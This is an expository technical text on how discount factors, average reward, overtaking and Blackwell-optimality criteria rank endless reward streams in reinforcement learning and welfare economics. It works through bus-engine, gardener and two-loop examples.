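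Asking people to compare options doesn't always solve the problem either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. These methods usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If each clip lasts one step, that sum is the immediate reward, and γ has no effect on which clip people choose. γ therefore can't be inferred from any amount of such data, even though different values can lead to different best policies. Knox and colleagues point out that prominent projects to fine-tune language models used clips of this length.

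They propose assuming instead that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one whose behaviour falls less far short of the best available. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, this assumption yields a reward and a discount factor with the right set of best policies, even if γ is unknown. But the method need not find the true γ. The three bus managers have the same regret for every one-step clip, so one-step comparisons cannot distinguish them. The learned pair would be good enough for running the same bus, but it might still lead to the wrong decision about the one due for scrap.

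## If later reward counts the same: totals, averages and overtaking

A designer who finds no good reason to discount could set γ to 1 and have the agent maximise the plain total. This works for a task with a fixed last step. In an endless task, most totals have no finite value, as with the bus engine, so the agent can't compare them. Even when every total is finite, there may be no best plan.

### When it always pays to wait

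Suppose an agent can collect a single payoff at a step of its choice, and all other rewards are zero. At step t the payoff is (t+1)/(t+2), so it is 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step and 3/4 at the one after, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Every plan has a total below 1, so no total diverges, but whichever step the agent picks, the payoff at the next one is slightly larger. There is therefore no best step, and an agent that keeps waiting as long as waiting would increase the payoff will never collect anything.

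Discounting produces a best date. At γ = 0.9, the payoff is worth 0.5 at t = 0, 0.6 at t = 1, 0.6075 at t = 2 and 0.583 at t = 3, so the agent acts at t = 2. In general, waiting one more step pays if γ × (t+2)/(t+3) is more than (t+1)/(t+2), which simplifies to:

(t+2)² < 1/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is the effective horizon, so the agent waits for roughly the square root of its effective horizon.

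| γ | Best date | Payoff collected | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | t = 2 | 0.750 | 0.608 |
| 0.99 | t = 8 or 9 (tie) | 0.900 or 0.909 | 0.830 |
| 0.999 | t = 30 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| 0.99999 | t = 315 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

As γ approaches 1, the value of the best plan rises towards 1 and its date gets later without limit. The best plans therefore approach waiting for ever, which is worth 0. So a designer can't find a best undiscounted plan here by solving the discounted problem and letting γ go to 1.

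Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes essentially the same problem for an agent with a known lifespan. The agent does best by acting at the last possible moment, so it waits longer if it lives longer, and an agent that lives forever never acts. Hutter summarizes this as "immortal agents are lazy". An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead also never acts, because at each step it puts off acting again.

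Economists have a cake-eating version of this problem, usually credited to David Gale's 1967 work on economic growth. Suppose a cake has to last for ever, and eating a share c of it in one period gives a welfare of c/(1+c), so each extra bite in the same period adds less. Eating it all at once gives 1/2, two equal slices in two periods give 2/3, and N equal slices in N periods give N/(N+1), the same as the payoffs for waiting. Dividing the cake equally among more periods always raises total welfare, but dividing it equally among infinitely many leaves nothing for any of them.

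The practical damage is limited. An agent that acts at step 98 gets 0.99, and no plan can beat that by more than 0.01, so a designer can choose a tolerable shortfall and have the agent act once waiting longer could gain no more than that. The designer should also ask whether the offer lasts for ever. If it has a one in a thousand chance of disappearing at each step, the random-ending identity implies that t = 30 is the best time to act, even for an agent with no impatience.

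The problem also needs infinitely many states, because the agent has to keep track of how long it has waited. If the payoff stopped growing at step 1,000, the agent could do no better than to act then. Blackwell proved that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every γ close enough to 1, so the best policy can't keep shifting to a longer wait as γ approaches 1, as it does here.

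### What the long-run average leaves out

The usual replacement for an infinite total is the average reward per step. As the bus example showed, temporary gains and losses don't affect it, and this can leave an agent with no guidance on an ordinary choice. Take a gardener who earns 2 every other day. She can start today, or do an odd job today for a payment of c and start tomorrow. Her income is one of these two streams:

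- **Start today:** 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- **Odd job first:** c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The numbers come from a three-state example in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017). Both streams average 1 per day, so by this criterion the gardener has no reason to prefer either, whatever reward the odd job adds or takes away.

The long-run average can be 0 even when the total reward grows without limit. Suppose a stream has a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at every other step. The rewards never stop, but only 19 of them fall in the first million steps, and the average tends to 0, the same as for a stream with no rewards.

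Under a given policy, a state is *recurrent* if an agent that leaves it is certain to return, and *transient* if there is some chance that it never will. In a process with finitely many states, the agent eventually leaves the transient states permanently, so the rewards it collects there don't affect the average. The same state can be recurrent under one policy and transient under another. If the bus manager replaces every worn engine, both low and high mileage are recurrent. If the manager never replaces one, low mileage is transient, and the average is the 0.2 earned with a worn engine.

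Transient states can still affect the average indirectly. If several groups of recurrent states have no path between them, the early steps determine which group the agent ends up in. For example, a robot that falls down a stairwell on its first day has a different long-run average from one that doesn't. The average includes this difference but leaves out one-time losses, such as the cost of repairing the stairs.

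If the process is sure to end, like a game of chess, the end is the only recurrent state, and the reward there is always 0. So every policy has an average reward of 0, whether it wins every game or loses them all. For tasks like this, the designer should use the total reward, which is finite if the expected length of the game is finite.

Another option is to treat the end of one game as the start of the next. The average reward per step is then the expected reward per game divided by the expected length of a game. This is a different objective from maximizing the total reward in a single game, and it is right only if another game really does follow. Suppose one way of playing earns 1 point in 20 steps, and another earns 1.5 points in 40. The slower way is better for a single game. With restarts, the faster way is better, because it earns 0.05 points per step and the slower way earns 0.0375.

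A long-run average may also fail to exist. Hutter's example is a reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, whose running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this can't happen with finitely many states and a policy that depends only on the current state. It can happen if the policy changes over time.

### An average over time is not an average over people

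When the stream records welfare, "average" can mean two things. Suppose 1 million people live in the first period and 9 million in the second, and nobody lives in both.

| | Welfare per person, period 1 | Welfare per person, period 2 | Average of the two periods | Average over all 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Plan B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

The average over time favours plan A because it weights the two periods equally, although nine times as many people live in the second. Each person in the first period therefore counts nine times as much as each person in the second. Opponents of pure time preference object to this kind of unequal treatment, and here it occurs without any discounting.

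Recording each period's total welfare avoids this. In millions, plan A has totals of 9 and 27, an average of 18 per period, while plan B has 3 and 45, an average of 24. The average per period now ranks the plans in the same order as the average per person, but only because both plans have the same population. If plan B also brought another million people into existence in the second period, each with a welfare of 1, its average per period would rise from 24 to 24.5 and its average per person would fall from 4.8 to about 4.5. Maximising average reward doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether adding such people is good, so long as the designer has noticed which average the reward measures.

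### Comparing running totals

Ramsey got around the infinite total by adding up shortfalls from Bliss. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi both proposed a method that needs no Bliss point, now called the *overtaking criterion*. It ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total is higher from some date on, and it gives every reward full weight.

In the version of the bus example where a low-mileage engine always lasts two periods, the manager who replaces worn engines is 0.7 behind after three steps, 0.1 ahead after four, and ahead at every step after that, so replacing is better. The comparison works even though both totals are infinite, because it uses only the difference between the running totals at each date.

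Economists use slightly different versions of the overtaking criterion, which can rank streams differently. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) compare several in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*. In von Weizsäcker's, a stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never behind after some date. Gale's *catching-up criterion*, from 1967, also allows it to be behind by an amount that shrinks to zero. Consider the stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the same stream delayed by one period, 0, 1/2, 1/4, …. Both add up to 1. The undelayed stream is always slightly ahead, so von Weizsäcker's version ranks it higher, but its lead shrinks to zero, so Gale's ranks the two equally. Gale's version is better for someone who wants streams with the same finite total to be equally good.

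The rule is just as demanding when it compares running totals. Suppose a society could either stay at a welfare of 0 forever or accept −1 a year for a million years and then get 0.001 a year forever after. The gains would make up for the loss after another billion years, so overtaking and the long-run average both rank the sacrifice above staying at 0. Any rule that lets a permanent gain, however small, outweigh every temporary loss has this consequence. This is an extreme form of the objection that Koopmans and Arrow raised about saving.

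Overtaking also leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Suppose the gardener's odd job pays 0.5. If she starts today, she is 1.5 ahead after one day, 0.5 behind after two, 1.5 ahead after three, and so on. Neither plan stays ahead. The same happens whenever the job pays between 0 and 2, so there is no overtaking-optimal policy, although the problem has only three states and no randomness. Jonsson notes that randomness doesn't always remove the difficulty.

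Some economists avoid it with a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy overtakes it. Both of the gardener's plans are then optimal. This definition seems too weak at the ends of the range, since most people would think an odd job paying 1.99 better than one paying 0.01.

Overtaking fails in a different way in the waiting problem. The criterion can rank every pair of plans. Acting at t = 5 is better than acting at t = 4, acting at t = 6 is better still, and acting at any time is better than never acting. But no plan is best, and a finer way of comparing streams wouldn't change that.

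### Average first, then bias

In operations research, Arthur Veinott built on Blackwell's idea of letting γ approach 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give the formula behind this approach. For a fixed policy and starting state,

discounted value = gain/(1−γ) + bias + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The gain is the long-run average reward, as before, and the *bias* is the total advantage or disadvantage that comes from the starting state. In most cases, the bias is the expected reward at each step minus the gain, summed over all steps.

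In the random version of the bus example, the best policy has a gain of 0.5. Starting from low mileage, the expected rewards differ from the gain by 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to a bias of 1/3. Starting from high mileage, the bias is −2/3. So in the long run, a manager who takes over a worn engine can expect a total reward 1 lower than a manager who takes over a good one. The gap between their expected running totals is 1.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 1.125 after three, and it approaches 1.

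| Policy, from low mileage | Gain | Bias | Gain/(1−γ) + bias, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.9 | Gain/(1−γ) + bias, γ = 0.99 | True value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at high mileage | 0.5 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 5.34 | 50.33 | 50.33 |
| Never replace | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.45 | 21.6 | 21.58 |

Never replacing the engine has the larger bias, because the manager collects the good early rewards and never pays for a new engine. But the difference of 0.3 in gain is multiplied by 1/(1−γ), so it comes to 3 at γ = 0.9 and 30 at γ = 0.99. When γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher gain has the higher discounted return, and the bias matters only if the gains are equal.

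Veinott turned this into a series of criteria, numbered from n = −1. Under criterion n, two policies are compared by subtracting the second's discounted value from the first's, dividing by (1−γ)^n, and taking the limit as γ approaches 1. The first policy is optimal if this limit is at least 0 against every other policy, from every starting state.

| n | What the criterion compares | What decides the ranking |
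|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1−γ) × the difference | Average reward only |
| 0 | The difference itself | Average reward, then bias |
| 1 | The difference ÷ (1−γ) | As for n = 0, then how early the rewards come |

Higher values of n break any remaining ties. In a process with a finite number of states, setting n to the number of states is enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that is best for every γ above some threshold.

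However, a designer who wants to treat all dates equally has a reason to stop at n = 0. The discounted values of a single reward of 1 now and a single reward of 1 at the next step differ by 1−γ. This difference shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the two are equal at n = 0. At n = 1 the designer divides the difference by 1−γ and gets 1, so the earlier reward is better. A Blackwell-optimal policy also chooses the earlier reward, because 1 is more than γ for every γ below 1. This hardly matters to an engineer, because getting the reward sooner doesn't reduce the total. But someone who thinks the date of a person's welfare is morally irrelevant shouldn't use the date even as a tie-breaker.

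### The same rule in economics

Jonsson and Voorneveld arrived at the n = 0 criterion from the welfare side. They wanted a ranking of endless streams that doesn't favour any generation, and they defined it by letting the discount factor in the usual discounted sum approach 1. Stream u is at least as good as stream v if

limit, as γ → 1, of Σ γᵗ(uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0

Jonsson and Voorneveld call this *limit-discounted utilitarianism*. The sum is the discounted value of u minus the discounted value of v. If u and v are the expected rewards from two policies, this is the inequality in Veinott's criterion at n = 0. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a lower limit, the lowest level that the sum keeps returning to, so that the definition also covers sums that never approach a single value.

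For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the rule is equivalent to one without discounting, which takes the difference between the two running totals at each date, as overtaking does, and averages these differences over time. For the gardener, the total from starting today minus the total from doing the odd job first is 2−c, −c, 2−c, −c and so on, which averages 1−c. She should therefore start today if the odd job pays less than 1, and do the odd job if it pays more. This makes sense because the odd job delays her regular work by a day, and a day of that work is worth 1 on average.

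Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize this into a *compensation principle*, under which postponing a stream by one period makes it no better or worse if welfare in the inserted period equals the stream's long-run average. The argument is short for a stream that alternates between two values, a and b. Suppose putting c in front makes the stream no better or worse. By stationarity, putting a second c in front makes no difference either, so c, c, a, b, a, b, … is exactly as good as a, b, a, b, a, b, …. These streams differ only in their first two periods, so 2c must equal a + b, and c is the average.

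Jonsson proves a stronger result for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. He assumes that a ranking satisfies five conditions:

- An improvement at one date, with no loss elsewhere, makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two dates makes no difference.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams leaves their order unchanged.
- Adding the same stream to both also leaves their order unchanged.
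- If one stream is better than another whenever both are cut off after n steps, for every n from some point on, it is at least as good when neither is cut off.

Among policies that depend only on the current state, any policy that such a ranking makes at least as good as all the others is also optimal at n = 0. The conditions don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Overtaking, for example, meets all five but doesn't always have one. But when there is an optimal policy, it could also be found by maximising average reward first and bias second.

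### Two streams under every rule

The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are a useful test because both give a reward of 1 every second period and differ only in whether the rewards start in the first period or the second.

| Rule | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 9 steps | 5 | 4 | 1, 0, … is better |
| Total over 10 steps | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| Infinite total | no finite value | no finite value | No ranking |
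| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 1, 0, … is better |
| Long-run average | 1/2 | 1/2 | Equal |
| Overtaking, if the lead must be permanent | ahead by 1, 0, 1, 0, … | | No ranking |
| Overtaking, if it is enough never to be behind | ahead by 1, 0, 1, 0, … | | 1, 0, … is better |
| Veinott's n = 0, or limit-discounted utilitarianism | ahead by 1/2 in the limit | | 1, 0, … is better |

The discounted difference is 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + …, which equals 1/(1+γ). It is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The running differences 1, 0, 1, 0, … also average to 1/2.

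Some economists think an impartial rule should count these two streams as equal. If every odd-numbered generation changes places with the one after it, one stream turns into the other, and nobody has gained or lost anything except an earlier date. This is an attractive thought, but it conflicts with stationarity and with the principle that an improvement for one generation is an improvement overall. Suppose the two streams are equally good, and put a 0 in front of each:

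- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is then exactly as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ….
- By assumption, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is also exactly as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ….
- So 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is exactly as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

But in the last comparison, the first generation has 1 in one stream and 0 in the other, and everyone else has the same in both. Requiring equality after infinitely many swaps of dates therefore means ignoring the first generation's loss or giving up stationarity. Temporal impartiality in the usual sense requires equality only after finitely many swaps. Limit-discounted utilitarianism satisfies that, so the advantage of 1/2 isn't pure time preference.

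The rule leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream that gains 1 at step 4, loses 1 at step 6, gains 1 at step 12, loses 1 at step 24, and so on at ever longer intervals. As γ approaches 1, its discounted sum keeps moving between 3/4 and 1, so the rule can't rank the stream against a single reward of 0.9 now. No stationary policy in a finite MDP produces such a stream, but a society that borrows and repays over ever longer periods could.

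### Why no formula can rank every stream

Four results in mathematical economics limit what kind of rule could fill these gaps. They concern rankings of endless welfare streams, where the ranking meets four conditions. It is complete, so it compares every pair of streams, and transitive, so it contains no cycles. It is impartial, so swapping the welfare at two dates leaves a stream equally good. It also satisfies *strong Pareto*, which means that a stream is better if it is better at some date and worse at none.

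Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no such ranking can be continuous (Zame 2007, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*). Continuity has the same meaning here as in Koopmans's axioms, with the distance between two streams measured by the largest gap at any date. The conflict is easiest to see with a looser measure, under which streams get closer if they do so at each date separately. One unit of welfare at date 1 is as good as one unit at date 1,000. As the unit is moved to later and later dates, the stream gets closer to one with no welfare at all, so continuity would make the unit worth nothing. But strong Pareto requires it to be worth something. Diamond's theorem is harder to prove because, under his measure, a stream with one unit stays at a distance of 1 from the empty stream, however late the unit comes.

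Diamond's result rules out impartial rankings in which a small enough change at every date never reverses a strict preference. Someone who already rejects Koopmans's continuity axiom loses nothing by accepting this.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula can represent such a ranking by giving each stream a single number, even if the ranking isn't continuous. To see why, suppose there were such a score. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each number r between 0 and 1, build a stream with welfare 1 at date n if the nth fraction on the list is below r, and 0 otherwise. Changing one of its 0s to a 1 must raise its score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. Take any larger number s. Its stream has a 1 wherever the stream for r does, and infinitely many more besides, so after at most one swap of dates, which doesn't change its score,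 it beats the improved stream for r. The gaps for different numbers therefore never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. That is impossible, because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

This means no return in the reinforcement learning sense can be impartial, respect every improvement and apply to all endless streams at the same time. The gain and bias don't contradict the theorem, because they are two numbers compared in order of priority, and no single number can replace them for all streams.

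Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without a score does exist. His proof doesn't describe one, because it uses the *axiom of choice*, which allows mathematicians to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking it.

Zame showed that this was unavoidable, even if the Pareto condition applies only when every generation is better off. If we draw two streams at random, with each generation's welfare equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that such a ranking places the second stream at least as high as the first has no defined value. It follows that the axioms used in almost all of economics and classical analysis, which include only a weaker form of the axiom of choice, can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it meets the conditions.

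Zame also claimed, wrongly, that any impartial ranking leaves almost all pairs of streams equal or unranked. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample, an impartial ranking that strictly orders almost every pair, and confirm that Zame's other theorems are sound. So an impartial ranking can be decisive, and the difficulty is in describing it.

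Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, similarly shows that if a complete ranking is impartial and respects improvements, then a non-Ramsey set exists. This is a mathematical object whose existence also depends on the axiom of choice. The working-paper version, Lauwers (2009), shows that the result holds even when each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1, and even if the ranking has to respond to improvements only when they benefit infinitely many generations.

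Any rule for endless streams that can be written down fails at least one of the conditions, and the rules in use differ in which one they fail.

| Rule | Ranks every pair of bounded streams | Treats dates equally | Respects an improvement at one date | Gives one number per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the average exists |
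| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit-discounted utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Economists, including Marcus Pivato, have also looked for axioms that lead to the long-run average. Any such set has to leave out strong Pareto, since a gain at a single date doesn't change the average.

Limit-discounted utilitarianism can't rank every pair of options, but this is harmless for most engineers. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, it ranks every pair of policies that depend only on the current state, and one such policy is always optimal. The designer can find it by keeping the policies with the highest gain and then choosing the one with the highest bias. Someone judging welfare over an open-ended future has no such guarantee, and may have to accept that some pairs of plans can't be ranked. This is a problem only if both plans are available and no other available plan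 is better than them.

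## Test whether the choice changes the best action

Discounted sums, averages and finite totals put very different numbers on the same plan, but an agent only needs to know which plan is best. Often that is the same plan under every rule, and then the designer can stop worrying about the choice. In a small problem, some algebra is enough to find out:

1. List the stationary policies, meaning those whose action depends only on the current state.
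2. Write each policy's discounted value as a function of γ, by solving its Bellman equation.
3. Find every γ at which two of these curves cross.
4. Find the best policy between each pair of neighbouring crossings. One test value of γ per interval is enough, because the order can't change within an interval.
5. Compare these winners with the policy that has the highest average and, if the task has a last step, with the one that has the highest total.

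The bus engine has four stationary policies. Two of them replace a low-mileage engine, which is never worthwhile, because the manager can run it for another period and still replace it later at the same price. Starting from low mileage, the other two are worth:

- **Replace at high mileage:** (1 − 0.25γ) / ((1−γ)(1 + 0.5γ))
- **Never replace:** (1 − 0.9γ) / ((1−γ)(1 − 0.5γ))

Both policies are worth 1 at γ = 0, and their values are equal again at γ = 14/23, or about 0.609. Starting from high mileage, their values are also equal at 0.609. A manager with a lower γ should never replace the engine, while one with a higher γ should replace it whenever mileage is high, which also gives the best average reward. The best policy is therefore the same whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99.

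### Two loops

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give an example in which γ changes the decision. In a version adapted for easier arithmetic, an agent at a junction chooses between two loops, each of which returns to the junction after five steps. The first loop gives a reward of 1 at its first step, the second gives a reward of 2 at its fifth step, and all other rewards are zero.

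Repeated forever, the first loop is worth 1/(1−γ⁵) and the second is worth 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). They are equal when 2γ⁴ = 1, which gives γ ≈ 0.841.

| Rule | First loop | Second loop | Better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | First |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | First |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | Second |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 | Second |
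| Long-run average | 0.2 | 0.4 | Second |
| Total over 4 steps | 1 | 0 | First |
| Total over 5 steps | 1 | 2 | Second |

The second reward is twice as large and comes four steps later, so the crossing point is where a four-step delay halves a reward's weight. The agent should wait for the second reward if the delay leaves more than half the weight.

When a task ends at a fixed step, the best plan may not be a stationary policy. Over six steps, repeating either loop gives a total of 2. An agent that takes the second loop and then starts the first collects 2 at step five and 1 at step six, for a total of 3. The designer therefore also has to consider policies that depend on the number of steps left.

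### An investment that pays back slowly

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and can give up 1,000 once to receive 1.01 per step from then on. The extra 0.01 per step has a discounted value of 0.01/(1−γ), so the investment is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.99999. At γ = 0.999, which many engineers would consider patient, the extra reward is worth 10.

Investing raises the long-run average from 1 to 1.01, so an agent that maximises that average always invests, and would do so even if the price were a billion. At the actual price of 1,000, investing is a mistake if the machine will run for only 50,000 steps, because the extra income then comes to 500. Maximising the total over the machine's lifetime gives the right answer if the designer knows roughly how long the machine will last. The break-even point is 100,000 steps, which is about 28 hours for an agent that acts once a second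 and 274 years for one that acts once a day.

In general, a discounting agent will give up a reward of c once to gain g per step forever only if γ > 1 − g/c. For any γ below 1, the agent will therefore turn down a small enough gain, even though the gain would eventually add up to many times c. Longer loops cause the same problem. If each loop took 70 steps, with the first giving its reward of 1 at the first step and the second giving its reward of 2 at the last, an agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the first loop and earn half the average reward it could have had.

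So no single γ is safe for every environment. Hutter's example is that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

### The best policy can change back

Even if a low and a high value of γ give the same policy, a value in between can give a different one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example in which an agent makes one choice and all rewards are zero after the first three steps. Plan A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Plan B gives 0, then 6, then −8, somewhat like a mine with a large clean-up bill.

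| | Rewards | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B | 0, 6, −8 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.72 | −1.08 |

Plan B is better only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. At lower values, the agent gives too little weight to the 6, and at higher values it gives too much weight to the clean-up. The average reward is 0 for both plans, so it can't rank them. The undiscounted total is 1 for plan A and −2 for plan B, so it favours plan A.

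Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that one can design a problem whose best policy changes at any even number of chosen discount factors. With six states and two actions, for example, it can change at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This is why the procedure includes finding every crossing.

### Why the changes must stop

By Blackwell's theorem, every finite MDP has a policy that stays best as γ approaches 1. The proof follows the same steps as the procedure.

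For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation per state. Solving these equations gives each state's value as a ratio of polynomials in γ, as in the two bus engine formulas. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points, so two different value curves cross only finitely often. Because there are finitely many stationary policies and starting states, there is a last crossing below γ = 1. Beyond it, no two curves change order, so the policy that is best there stays best as γ rises to 1.

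Smallwood added in 1966 that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is best throughout. The bus engine and the two loops have two intervals each, and the choice between plans A and B has three.

Writing out every curve soon becomes impractical, since 20 states with three actions each give about 3.5 billion policies. Most of the comparisons are unnecessary, because a policy is best at a given γ if no change of action in a single state would improve it. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. In this example, it leaves only 40 changes to check for each policy. A designer can solve the problem at one γ, find the next γ at which one of the 40 changes becomes an improvement, and solve it again just above that point. Repeating these steps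 traces out the intervals one by one.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises an expected return. In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain why the theorem does not directly apply to agents that dislike risk. They use a standard exponential measure of risk, under which the agent's aversion to risk in effect shrinks by a factor of γ per step. At γ = 0.9, its aversion to a gamble 20 steps away is about 12 per cent of its aversion to the same gamble now. The best action in the same state can therefore change over time, so the proof can no longer rely on a finite list of policies. A weaker result holds, at least when every state can follow every other. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent gets the best long-run average adjusted for risk by always using the rule it would use at some fixed step, such as the tenth.

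### How close to 1 is close enough

The *Blackwell threshold* is the γ above which every policy that is best for a discounting agent is also Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often confused this with the γ from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays best. Suppose their agent also has a plan C, which pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Plan A is best from γ = 0.5 upwards, but plan C ties with it at exactly γ = 0.75, where both are worth 1, so the Blackwell threshold is 0.75. A program that solves the problem at that γ might return plan C, whose undiscounted total is only 0.89.

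If the designer knew the threshold, or any number above it, they could find a Blackwell-optimal policy with ordinary discounted methods. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first such number that works for any finite MDP with rational data. Allamigeon and colleagues have since found a much lower one. For n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, their result guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy whenever

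(1−γ)/γ < 1 / (4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × B)

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n+1, such as 252 when n is 9.

The table shows both results applied to the two loops, the investment, and a third problem that Allamigeon and colleagues use as an extreme example. In a version with 21 states, an agent can do nothing and earn 0, or pay 1 to start a series of coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row bring an income of 1 per step for ever, but any tail sends the agent back to the start, where it must pay again to retry. Success takes about a million attempts on average.

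| | Two loops | Investment | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| True distance of the threshold from 1 | 0.16 | 0.00001 | 0.00000095 |
| Distance guaranteed by Grand-Clément and Petrik | 2 × 10⁻¹³² | 4 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹¹⁵² |
| Distance guaranteed by Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.0005 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

In ordinary computer arithmetic, a γ that is 10⁻¹³² below 1 rounds to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik's result is still useful in theory, because the number of digits grows slowly enough for exact methods to solve the problem in polynomial time. The newer result is practical for the two loops, although it still requires a γ of 0.9995 when 0.85 would be enough. It can't improve very much in general, because the coin problem shows that the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is sometimes unavoidable.

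Some limit on how finely the rewards can vary is also necessary, because shrinking the investment's gain towards zero moves the threshold arbitrarily close to 1, even with only two states.

A threshold close to 1 doesn't show how much an agent would lose by using a lower γ. An agent that wrongly refuses the investment loses 1 per cent of its income, while one that wrongly refuses the coin tosses loses all of it.

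A much lower γ is enough if nothing in the environment is random and the designer cares only about the average. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that γ can then be as far from 1 as 1/(8Wn³), and *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) describes this bound as tight. Full Blackwell optimality is harder because it also requires breaking ties between policies with the same average. Allamigeon and colleagues construct problems without randomness in which the threshold approaches 1 faster than any inverse power of n.

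### Why a learning agent rarely knows the threshold

All these formulas require n, W and M, which an agent that learns from experience usually doesn't know at the start. Naik and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent also has to learn. They add that most methods for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, so choosing an extremely high γ to be safe can prevent the agent from learning anything useful.

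More data can weaken the guarantee. If a designer estimates each transition probability from 1,000 observations, the estimates are multiples of 1/1,000, so M is 1,000. With ten states, Mⁿ⁻¹ is 10²⁷. Collecting ten times as many observations improves the estimates but multiplies Mⁿ⁻¹ by a billion.

The worst cases may be rare in problems without chance. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies games in which two opponents take turns moving a token around a network. An adversary chooses the rewards, and then a small random amount changes each one. The paper's method works through discount factors of about 0.63, 0.86, 0.95, 0.98 and so on, cutting the distance from 1 by the same proportion each time. Its expected running time is proved to be polynomial in the size of the network, for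 averages as well as discounted sums. This makes sense if extreme thresholds depend on rewards that nearly cancel, since random changes would usually prevent this. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo note that earlier work rules out the same guarantee for this kind of method when the moves themselves involve chance.

A designer with a complete model can find the best average directly using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, without needing the threshold.

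### Settling for nearly the best average

A policy whose average is within 0.01 of the best is good enough for most purposes, and a much lower γ is often enough to find one. How much lower depends on the *span*, H, the difference between the highest and lowest bias of any state under the best policy. H is 1 for the bus engine, whose biases are 1/3 and −2/3, and 3.2 for the two loops.

Maximising a discounted sum instead of the average can lower the average reward per step by up to about (1−γ) × H, as *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) notes, and more data won't remove this error. To get within ε of the best average, the designer therefore needs an effective horizon of roughly H/ε. For the bus engine and an error of 0.01, that means a γ of about 0.99. The actual error at 0.99 is zero because 0.99 is above the Blackwell threshold, but the designer doesn't need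 to know the threshold to choose this γ.

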